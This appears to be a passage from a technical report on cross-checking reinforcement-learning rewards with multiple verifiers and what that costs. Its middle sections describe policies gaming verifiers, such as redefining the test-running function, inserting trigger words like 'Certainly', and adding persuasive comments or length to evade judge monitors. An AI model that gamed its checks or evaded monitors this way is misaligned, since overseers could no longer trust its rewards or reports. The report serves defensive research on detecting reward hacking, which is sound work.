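"Either" doesn't always have the higher J, because adding a judge can raise the share of wrong rollouts accepted by more than it raises the share of correct ones. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tested verifiers on 750 responses to mathematical problems whose answers are hard to check. The best rule-based checker accepted 68.4% of correct responses and no wrong ones, for a J of 0.68. A reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 91.7% of correct responses at its most lenient pass mark,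 but also 46.4% of wrong ones. An "either" rule combining the two would accept at least 46.4% of wrong responses, so its J couldn't exceed 0.54 even if it accepted every correct response.

### Gains from rescuing rejected answers

In practice, "either" usually means the cascade described earlier, which does not catch exploits of the checker. Huang and colleagues added an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter judge to Math-Verify this way, and the average over six mathematics benchmarks rose 2.3 points, from 55.0 to 57.3. The largest improvement was on problems from the 2024 AIME competition (15.3 to 20.4). On general science, where the checker rejects more correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points. The fine-tuned judge that the policy later learned to fool raised the mathematics average by only 0.6 points.

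Xu and colleagues built TinyV, another 1.5-billion-parameter judge, specifically to rescue correct answers that Prime Verifier had rejected. They trained two policies with and without it:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, checker alone | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, checker alone | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH | 72.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
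| AMC | 44.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| Olympiad | 31.7 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Average | 51.8 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 60.0 |

Most of the gain is on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues chose because rule-based checkers tend to reject correct answers to them. Without it, the average gain is 0.2 points for the first policy and 1.6 for the second. The training questions were also ones where the checker had already rejected correct answers, so the gain might be smaller with a typical dataset.

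Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues don't report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers. Accepting wrong answers is the main risk of an "either" rule. They also mention that the judge xVerify classifies answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, but using it instead of Math-Verify to assign rewards improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

Tao and colleagues combine a checker and a reward model without letting the reward model overrule the checker. The checker's verdict places each rollout in a high or a low band of rewards, and the reward model's score sets the exact reward within that band. If each band extends 0.1 either side of the usual reward of 0 or 1, rejected rollouts earn between −0.1 and 0.1 and accepted ones between 0.9 and 1.1. On hard-to-check problems, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained this way scored 66.3, compared with 57.1 for the checker alone and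 54.6 for the reward model alone. Blending the two scores directly made training unstable.

This design offers little protection against tampering. A rollout that fools the checker still earns at least 0.9, however badly the reward model scores it. The reward model also has more influence than the narrow bands suggest. If the checker rejects all eight rollouts in a group, their rewards differ by at most 0.2, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so even small differences produce large advantages. With evenly spaced scores, the top rollout has an advantage of +1.53. On problems that the policy can't solve, the reward model alone therefore determines what the policy learns. Some reassuring evidence comes from a study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, where policies exploited a process reward model when it set the reward directly, but not when training used it only after every rollout had failed.

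### One flagged rollout in a group of eight

The other options are easiest to compare within a single group. Suppose the checker accepts three of eight rollouts, and the judge rejects one of those three, which sets off an alarm. The developer can pay for the flagged rollout anyway, drop it before calculating the group average, set its reward to 0, or set it to −1. These are the resulting advantages:

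| Treatment | Flagged rollout | The two other accepted rollouts | The five rejected rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and log | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Drop | no effect | +1.58 | −0.63 |
| Reward of 0 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Reward of −1 | −1.88 | +1.46 | −0.21 |

If the flagged rollout was tampered with, rewarding it reinforces the tampering as strongly as the two correct solutions are reinforced. Dropping the rollout removes that reinforcement. A reward of 0, which the "both" rule also gives, treats it like any other wrong answer. A reward of −1 strongly discourages tampering but leaves the policy with little reason to avoid ordinary wrong answers.

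If the alarm was false, the rollout should get the reward. Dropping it wastes a good example, and a reward of 0 or −1 teaches the policy to avoid a correct solution. In the earlier example with 10,000 rollouts, the judge rejected 212 that the checker had accepted, but only 40 of those were tampered. Penalising all 212 would discourage more than four correct rollouts for every tampered one.

False alarms do less harm if the policy can find another way to give a correct answer. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training small models to add and subtract decimals, using a verifier that was exact except for planted faults. One version rejected every correct answer written in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved, but later than with a clean verifier. A judge that always objected to `calendar.isleap(year)`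 might similarly teach a policy to write out the leap-year rule. But if the judge rejects every correct solution to some type of problem, penalties leave the policy with nothing to learn from.

Dropping a flagged rollout and giving it 0 have the same effect when it is the only one in its group that the checker accepted, because all the remaining rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. Rewarding it would give it an advantage of +2.65. A reward of −1 would discourage it, but would also give the seven ordinary failures a positive advantage of +0.38. The flagged rollout was often the only accepted one on the hard problems where Lyu and colleagues found exploitation.

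If the same disagreement recurs across many rollouts of one task, the cause may be a faulty or poisoned environment, and penalizing the rollouts would add to the damage. It is safer to remove the whole task from training until someone has examined it.

### Dropping and penalising in full training runs

Researchers have compared the two treatments directly by training Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on LeetCode programming problems with a loophole. The model could make any solution pass by defining its own version of the function that ran the tests. Without intervention, it learned to do this within 80 to 100 steps, and by the end of training it cheated on about 79% of test problems.

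The researchers then added monitors that flagged cheating, and either dropped the flagged rollouts or applied a penalty equal to the reward for passing. They ran each combination three times. With an exact monitor, penalties reduced cheating to about 0% and dropping reduced it to 0.9%. Both resulting policies solved more problems than a policy trained without the loophole.

Dropping flagged solutions was slightly less effective than penalizing them because the monitor flagged only wrong solutions that passed through the loophole. Some correct solutions also replaced the test function and kept their reward, so the model continued to replace it more often. A penalty discouraged this when the solution was wrong.

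The difference between penalizing flagged rollouts and dropping them was larger with imperfect monitors. One monitor, a Claude Haiku 4.5 judge, caught roughly 85% to 95% of the cheating but judged only half of all rollouts correctly because it raised so many false alarms. Penalizing the rollouts it flagged still limited cheating, but when the researchers dropped them instead, the policy learned to cheat in two of three runs. Across all the imperfect monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four runs with dropping and one with penalties.

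With equally accurate monitors, however, policies trained with penalties solved about 2.3 percentage points fewer problems than those trained by dropping rollouts. This fits the arithmetic above, since dropping a correct solution after a false alarm only wastes it, while penalizing it discourages it.

Each treatment also failed in a different way. In one run, the monitor flagged more than half of the rollouts, and the few cheats it missed dominated what was left of each update. In another, the researchers artificially reduced the monitor's accuracy to 90%. Enough cheating rollouts escaped the penalty that cheating still earned more than the average rollout, so it spread. These failures appeared in only one or two runs each, and the experiment covers only one model and one loophole.

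### Using a trusted verifier some of the time

If a trusted verifier is too expensive to use throughout training, it could set the reward at regular intervals. Egashira and colleagues tried this with the flawed verifiers from their arithmetic experiment. One accepted any response containing "Certainly", and the policy trained on it got stuck at 64.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for a clean verifier. Another had the "python" flaw described at the start, which made accuracy collapse.

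Using the exact verifier on one step in ten was enough to help with "Certainly": the policy kept improving, but more slowly than with a clean verifier. With "python", accuracy still collapsed, but slightly later. Preventing that collapse required using the exact verifier on every second step.

The exploit usually survived even when accuracy recovered. The policy learned to include the trigger word along with correct reasoning, so the flawed verifier accepted everything and provided no information. All the useful learning then came from the steps with the exact verifier. A policy trained this way may perform well but then exploit the flawed verifier if the trusted checks stop.

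Egashira and colleagues also tested exploits that worked only some of the time. When the trigger "python" got wrong answers rewarded 80% of the time, training slowed considerably but didn't fully collapse. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the trigger at all, and learning was almost as fast as with a clean verifier.

This suggests that a reference verifier with a veto doesn't have to catch every exploit. However, the researchers chose at random which triggers would fail, so the policy couldn't learn to predict them, whereas a judge's misses tend to follow a pattern. If a judge catches half of all cheating rollouts but always misses those with a reassuring comment, the policy can learn to add the comment and get the reward every time.

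### Correcting the update with audits

Training can also use a sample of second verdicts to adjust the update as a whole, without changing individual rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that sends about 10% of a checker's rejections to a small verifier, estimates the checker's false negative rate, and uses that estimate to correct the update. In a test where the false negatives depended on the format of the answer, the policy scored 31.2 with the correction and 20.4 without it. Nobody has tested the method against false positives that a policy can exploit.

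Moya and colleagues use their audits of accepted responses to correct for false positives. Ordinary training changes the policy's parameters in a direction g, which makes accepted responses more likely. From the audits, Moya and colleagues estimate another direction, h, which would make wrong accepted responses more likely. Subtracting h from the update would discourage those errors, but could also make correct responses rarer, because the same parameters produce both. They therefore remove the part of h that lies along g before subtracting the rest:

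new update = g − λ × (h − part of h along g)

The number λ sets the strength of the correction. In a simple case with two parameters, let g = (3, 0), h = (1, 2) and λ = 1. The part of h along g is (1, 0), so the new update is (3, −2). For small steps, multiplying an update by g or h (as a dot product) gives the change in the probability of all accepted responses or of wrong accepted ones:

| Update | All accepted responses | Wrong accepted responses | Correct responses |
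|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, (3, 0) | +9 | +3 | +6 |
| Corrected, (3, −2) | +9 | −1 | +10 |

Acceptance rises as fast as before, but all of the increase now comes from correct responses. In the digit-replacement task described earlier, ordinary training ended with 2.2% of responses correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when Moya and colleagues audited every accepted response, and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter of them.

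The task was simple and the audits were always right. The method also assumes that the verifier never rejects correct work, but most checkers sometimes do. If a language-model judge did the audits, its mistakes would weaken the correction, and a policy might learn to exploit them.

Auditing more of the responses on which verifiers disagree could make the audits more efficient. Moya and colleagues' estimate of h remains unbiased with unequal sampling if every accepted response has a known chance of being audited and each error found is weighted by the inverse of that chance. In the example with 10,000 rollouts, a developer could audit all 212 that the checker accepted and the judge rejected, plus 5% of the 3,278 that both accepted. That would take about 376 audits, compared with 873 for a random quarter of everything the checker accepted. But the 5% sample would have only a 40% chance of including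 any of the 10 tampered rollouts that both verifiers accepted. Each one found would count 20 times, so the correction would vary a lot between updates.

### When the alarm becomes a target

The main argument against using an alarm to change the reward is that the policy can learn to evade the alarm without giving up cheating. Once a judge's rejection lowers the policy's reward, the judge is effectively part of the training verifier, and the policy can gain reward by exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

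Suppose a group of eight contains two correct rollouts, four ordinary failures and two cheats that both fool the checker. The judge catches one of the cheats but misses the other, which has a persuasive comment. Their advantages depend on how the developer treats the alarm:

| Treatment of the caught cheat | Cheat that the judge caught | Cheat that the judge missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and log | +1.00 | +1.00 |
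| Drop | no effect | +1.15 |
| Reward of 0 | −0.77 | +1.29 |

Logging reinforces both cheats equally, so the policy has no incentive to add the comment. The other two treatments favour the cheat that evades the judge. A reward of 0 suppresses known cheating best, but it also gives the policy the strongest incentive to cheat in ways the judge can't see.

The runs with Qwen3-4B contain some signs that the policy learned to evade the monitors. When the policy learned to cheat despite a monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over training, while in the other runs it changed little. In one of the runs with cheating, the policy's responses became unusually long, and the judge was less accurate on long responses. There were too few runs to establish that the policy had learned evasion, but other experiments have found that policies can learn to evade both probes, which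 read a model's internal activity, and monitors that read its written reasoning.

The usual solution is to keep at least one reference verifier out of the reward. For example, a checker and one judge could set the reward while a second judge only logs its verdicts. If the policy learns to fool the first judge, the second may still reject its answers. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the outside judge, and Gupta and Joshi recommend recording a trusted reward alongside the training reward. The outside verifier should differ from the training judge as much as possible, since some policies have fooled judges that had no part in their reward.

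Logging alone doesn't stop the policy from earning rewards for cheating. By the time an alarm goes off, the verifier may already have rewarded the exploit hundreds of times, as in Lyu and colleagues' runs. The developer then has to pause training, repair the flawed verifier and return to a checkpoint from before the exploit spread. A developer who repeatedly keeps the checkpoints that the outside verifier scores highest is still selecting for policies that satisfy it. A few such decisions should distort its scores much less than thousands of training updates would, but Gupta and Joshi list protecting the trusted verifier from exploitation as an open problem.

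## What does it cost to run several verifiers on each rollout?

An extra verifier can require processor time for rules and tests, tokens for language-model judges, and hours of human review for alarms. It can also delay training if the training step has to wait for a verdict. With short rollouts and a cheap judge, human review is by far the largest expense. With long agent rollouts and several frontier judges, the tokens alone can cost millions of dollars, so the developer has to decide which rollouts each verifier checks.

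### The cost formula

The cost of cross-checking a training run is roughly

cost = N × (f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … + a × h) + T × g

N is the number of rollouts. Each verifier checks a fraction f of them at a cost of c per verdict, and both values can differ between verifiers. People review a fraction a of the rollouts at a cost of h each. The verifiers add T hours to the run, and the training hardware costs g per hour.

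For a rule-based checker or a test suite, c is the processor time multiplied by its price. For a judge that the developer pays for by the token, it is

c = (tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price) / 1,000,000

with both prices per million tokens. A judge that reads 3,000 tokens at $0.10 per million and writes 300 at $0.50 per million costs $0.00045 per verdict, or $4.50 for 10,000 verdicts.

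The delay, T, depends mostly on whether a verdict affects the reward. The policy can't learn from a group of rollouts until the training verifier has scored all of them. Suppose each step has 2,048 rollouts and each rollout needs 30 processor-seconds of tests. The tests take four minutes per step with 256 processors and 30 seconds with 2,048. If training stops while they run, the total wait over 1,000 steps is 67 hours with 256 processors and about 8 hours with 2,048, for the same amount of processor time. If the tests have a five-minute time limit, a single program that hangs makes the whole step wait that long. A stricter limit shortens the wait but rejects more slow, correct programs.

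The update doesn't use the reference verifier's verdict, so that verifier can run later on other machines and add nothing to T.

### Overheads in real training runs

Two of the mathematics studies discussed earlier measured how much a small judge slowed training. Xu and colleagues report that TinyV added 6% to the average time per step. Huang and colleagues report that their hybrid verifier, the cascade that improved on the checker alone, added 25.7% to training time.

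| | TinyV | Hybrid verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time | 6% | 25.7% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion parameters, answers True or False | 1.5 billion parameters, reasons before its verdict |
| Rollouts per step | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Maximum length of a rollout | 3,072 or 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| Hardware | 8 A100 GPUs | 32 H100 GPUs |

The judge's reasoning probably accounts for much of the difference. Xu and colleagues also built a version of TinyV that writes an analysis before its verdict. Training took 53.73 hours with this version and 18.71 hours with the one that answers immediately, and the resulting policies performed about equally well.

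Huang and colleagues ran the judge on the same GPUs as the policy and moved it out of GPU memory when idle. Their runs took about three days each, so the 25.7% comes to 15 to 18 hours, or roughly 470 to 590 GPU-hours. A developer can also give the judge its own GPUs or run it as a separate server, which reduces competition for hardware but means paying for more hardware.

Both figures come from cascades, so they don't include judging the rollouts that the checker accepts. In the earlier example with 10,000 rollouts, judging those too would increase the judge's work by just over half.

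The panel in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cost much more per response because it needed three frontier-judge calls for every rubric criterion. The researchers used it only at checkpoints, but 300 test prompts with ten criteria each would still take 9,000 calls per checkpoint.

### A budget for two million rollouts

Suppose a training run has 1,000 steps, with 256 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt, for a total of 2,048,000 rollouts. Every verifier checks every rollout, and a language-model judge reads 3,000 tokens and writes 300 per rollout.

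GPT-6 Luna, a small model, costs $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list. For the frontier judges, a newer edition of OpenAI's *Flagship models* puts GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40. Claude Fable 5.2 has the same prices, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement, and Google Cloud charges $4 and $20 for Gemini 4 Argon. The last column repeats the calculation for agent rollouts, where a judge reads 100,000 tokens instead of 3,000:

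| Judge | Short rollouts | Agent rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $922 | $20,787 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $73,728 | $1,662,976 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $73,728 | $1,662,976 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $36,864 | $831,488 |
| The three frontier judges together | $184,320 | $4,157,440 |

The three frontier judges cost 200 times as much as the small one. On agent rollouts, even the small judge costs more than $20,000, and nearly all of that is for input tokens.

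The estimate of 300 output tokens is low for a judge that reasons at length, because providers bill reasoning as output. If each judge wrote 3,000 tokens, the frontier panel would cost four times as much on short rollouts, or $737,280, but only 13% more on agent rollouts. Very long rollouts can also cost more per token. For example, Google Cloud doubles the input price of an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, when a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens.

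At 30 processor-seconds per rollout, the tests use about 17,100 processor-hours. OpenAI rents containers (isolated environments for running code) at $0.03 per 20 minutes for the smallest size, with a five-minute minimum. If each container provides one processor and each rollout gets its own container, the tests cost $15,360, and 90% of that pays for unused time. Running ten rollouts one after another in each container would lower the bill to $1,536, but the saving isn't worth the risk, because code from one rollout could tamper with the tests for the next. Developers with their own machines can start a fresh environment for each rollout without paying a minimum charge.

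A rule-based checker is even cheaper. Even if it took one second per answer, checking every rollout would use about 570 processor-hours, or roughly $51 at the same container price with no idle time.

### Reviewing the flags

In the earlier example, the checker accepted and the judge rejected 212 of every 10,000 rollouts. At that rate, the run produces about 43,400 flags. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take about 3,600 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. At $50 an hour, the review would cost about $181,000, nearly as much as running three frontier judges on every short rollout.

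A third verifier can reduce this review work cheaply because it only has to check the flagged rollouts. GPT-6 Luna could judge all 43,400 for about $20, and GPT-6.2 Astra for about $1,560. In the example, requiring a third verifier to agree with the judge left 41 flags per 10,000 rollouts. That is about 8,400 flags and 700 hours of review, which saves 2,900 hours.

As before, the third verifier would also dismiss some tampered rollouts. It would save less review time if it shared the judge's errors. If it repeated half of the judge's wrong rejections, review would still take about 2,000 hours.

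A developer who only wants to know whether tampering is spreading can review a random sample of flagged rollouts. Reviewing 400 from different prompts takes 33 hours and would usually estimate the share with tampering to within about four percentage points. The developer still needs a general rule for what reward to give the other 43,000 flagged rollouts.

Five minutes may be enough to review a short mathematical solution, but an agent rollout of 100,000 tokens is roughly 75,000 words and would take about five hours to read in full. A reviewer can work much faster by starting with the files the policy changed and the passage the judge flagged, although the review then depends partly on the judge's output.

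### Sending fewer rollouts to the judge

The fraction f is usually the easiest part of the formula to reduce. These are the costs of the three frontier judges if the training verifier accepts 34.9% of rollouts, as the checker did in the example:

| Rollouts judged | Short rollouts | Agent rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| All | $184,320 | $4.16 million |
| All accepted rollouts | $64,300 | $1.45 million |
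| 10% of accepted rollouts | $6,430 | $145,000 |
| 1% of accepted rollouts | $640 | $14,500 |

Judging only accepted rollouts saves 65% and keeps the disagreements that are most useful for detecting reward hacking, but the monitor could miss an altered answer key that makes correct answers fail. Judging a small sample of rejected rollouts as well would recover some of the missing disagreements.

Sampling saves more but takes longer to reveal a rare exploit. Suppose the policy uses an exploit in 0.5% of its rollouts, or about ten per step, the training verifier always accepts it, and the judge catches it 80% of the time. Judging every accepted rollout would flag about eight exploits per step, a 10% sample would flag about four every five steps, and a 1% sample would flag about one every 12 steps. Honest disagreements would still outnumber the flagged exploits by about four to one, so the developer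 would need many steps to notice the increase in disagreements.

The same idea applies to tests: stopping a run at the first failure greatly reduces the processor time used by wrong programs. If the 65.1% of rollouts that fail do so after an average of five seconds, while the others use the full 30, the total falls from 17,100 processor-hours to about 7,800. Running the fastest tests first saves even more time. However, stopping early means that the log shows only the first failed test, which makes it harder to tell a program that is wrong throughout from one that fails a single faulty test.

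Checkpoint tests reduce the number of judgements further. In a 1,000-step run, testing 300 prompts every 25 steps gives 40 checkpoints. With ten criteria per prompt and the short-rollout prices above, a three-judge panel would cost about $10,800, compared with $1.84 million for applying the same rubrics to all 2,048,000 training rollouts. These tests can show that a policy has started to exploit its judge, but they don't identify which training rollouts earned reward wrongly. They can also miss an exploit that works only on particular training tasks, such as a task with a poisoned test file.

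The calls in a rubric panel share much of their input, and providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to store GPT-6.2 Astra's input for 30 minutes and $0.40 per million to reuse it. Checking ten criteria against one 100,000-token rollout would normally cost about $8 in input. Storing the rollout on the first call and reusing it on the other nine reduces the cost to about $1.36 without changing what the judge reads.

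### Scoring saved rollouts later

A reference verifier that runs after the step can use spare hardware or discounted services. OpenAI takes 30% off GPT-6.2 Astra's standard price for eligible background requests with a two-hour completion window, and 40% off with an eight-hour window. The larger discount would reduce the cost of running Astra on the short rollouts from $73,728 to about $44,200. Anthropic halves the price of Claude Mythos 5.1 for batch processing.

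The disadvantage is that training continues while the verdicts are pending. Xu and colleagues' 18.71-hour run made 12 passes over 5,000 questions in batches of 128, which is about 25 steps per hour. At that speed, a policy would train for another 50 steps during a two-hour wait and 200 during an eight-hour wait. In the LeetCode experiment described earlier, the policy learned to cheat within 80 to 100 steps, so a similar exploit could spread before an eight-hour wait ended. A cheap judge could score each step immediately, and the frontier judges could check a sample later.

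The developer also has to save everything the later verifiers will need. The text of two million agent rollouts, at about four bytes per token, takes up roughly 0.8 terabytes. The files and databases that each agent changed may take up far more space, but a verifier needs them to rerun the tests or inspect the final state.

### Using a smaller judge

A smaller judge can be nearly as accurate as a larger one, but some cheap judges are much less accurate. Among the candidate judges compared with the rubric panel's majority vote, GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model about a sixth of the size, agreed on 90.4% in medicine and 90.8% in science. GPT-4o-mini, which was much cheaper to run than GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on only 82.9% and 75.8%, and policies trained against it learned to exploit its mistakes.

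Another approach is to train a small model to imitate a large panel. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, which combines the scores of 33 open reward models and judges. It estimates each verifier's reliability mostly without labels and gives the more reliable ones more weight. The researchers used it to choose the best of 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

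Weaver's weighting mattered more than the number of verifiers. Weaver chose a correct answer 87.7% of the time on average, compared with 69.1% for a plain average of ten highly ranked reward models and 72.7% for the top-ranked model alone. When verifiers were added in order of accuracy, the gains also shrank, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to shared biases on hard examples.

They then trained a 396-million-parameter model to predict Weaver's combined score from the question and the answer. On graduate-level science questions, it kept about 98% of Weaver's performance and cut the computation for verification by 99.97%. The reduction is about 97% if the total includes the computation for generating the 100 answers. The small model runs on one GPU, whereas each of the 70-billion-parameter verifiers it replaced needed a machine with eight.

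This result may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained and tested the small model on answers from the same policy, and that policy wasn't learning from the small model's scores. A policy's answers change during training, and they may come to exploit weaknesses in the small model that the original panel didn't have. For example, fine-tuning made Huang and colleagues' judge easier to fool.

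Distillation also reduces 33 verdicts to one score, which no longer shows which verifiers disagreed. The small model can still serve as one reference verifier alongside a checker or a test suite. Running the full panel on a random sample of rollouts would show whether the small model's scores were drifting from the panel's.

### Falling prices

The price of small judges has dropped quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, three weeks after introducing it, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). The new price was $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. Judging the 2,048,000 short rollouts would have cost about $9,800 before the cut and $1,966 after it. The same work costs $922 with GPT-6 Luna, so the cost has fallen more than tenfold in under five months. Axios reports that OpenAI made its systems more efficient and faced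 pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

Frontier judges have become cheaper more slowly. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra cost 20% less per token than Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, respectively. Gemini 4 Argon's price doubled on December 1, 2026, when a promotion ended, which added $18,432 to the cost of judging the short rollouts.
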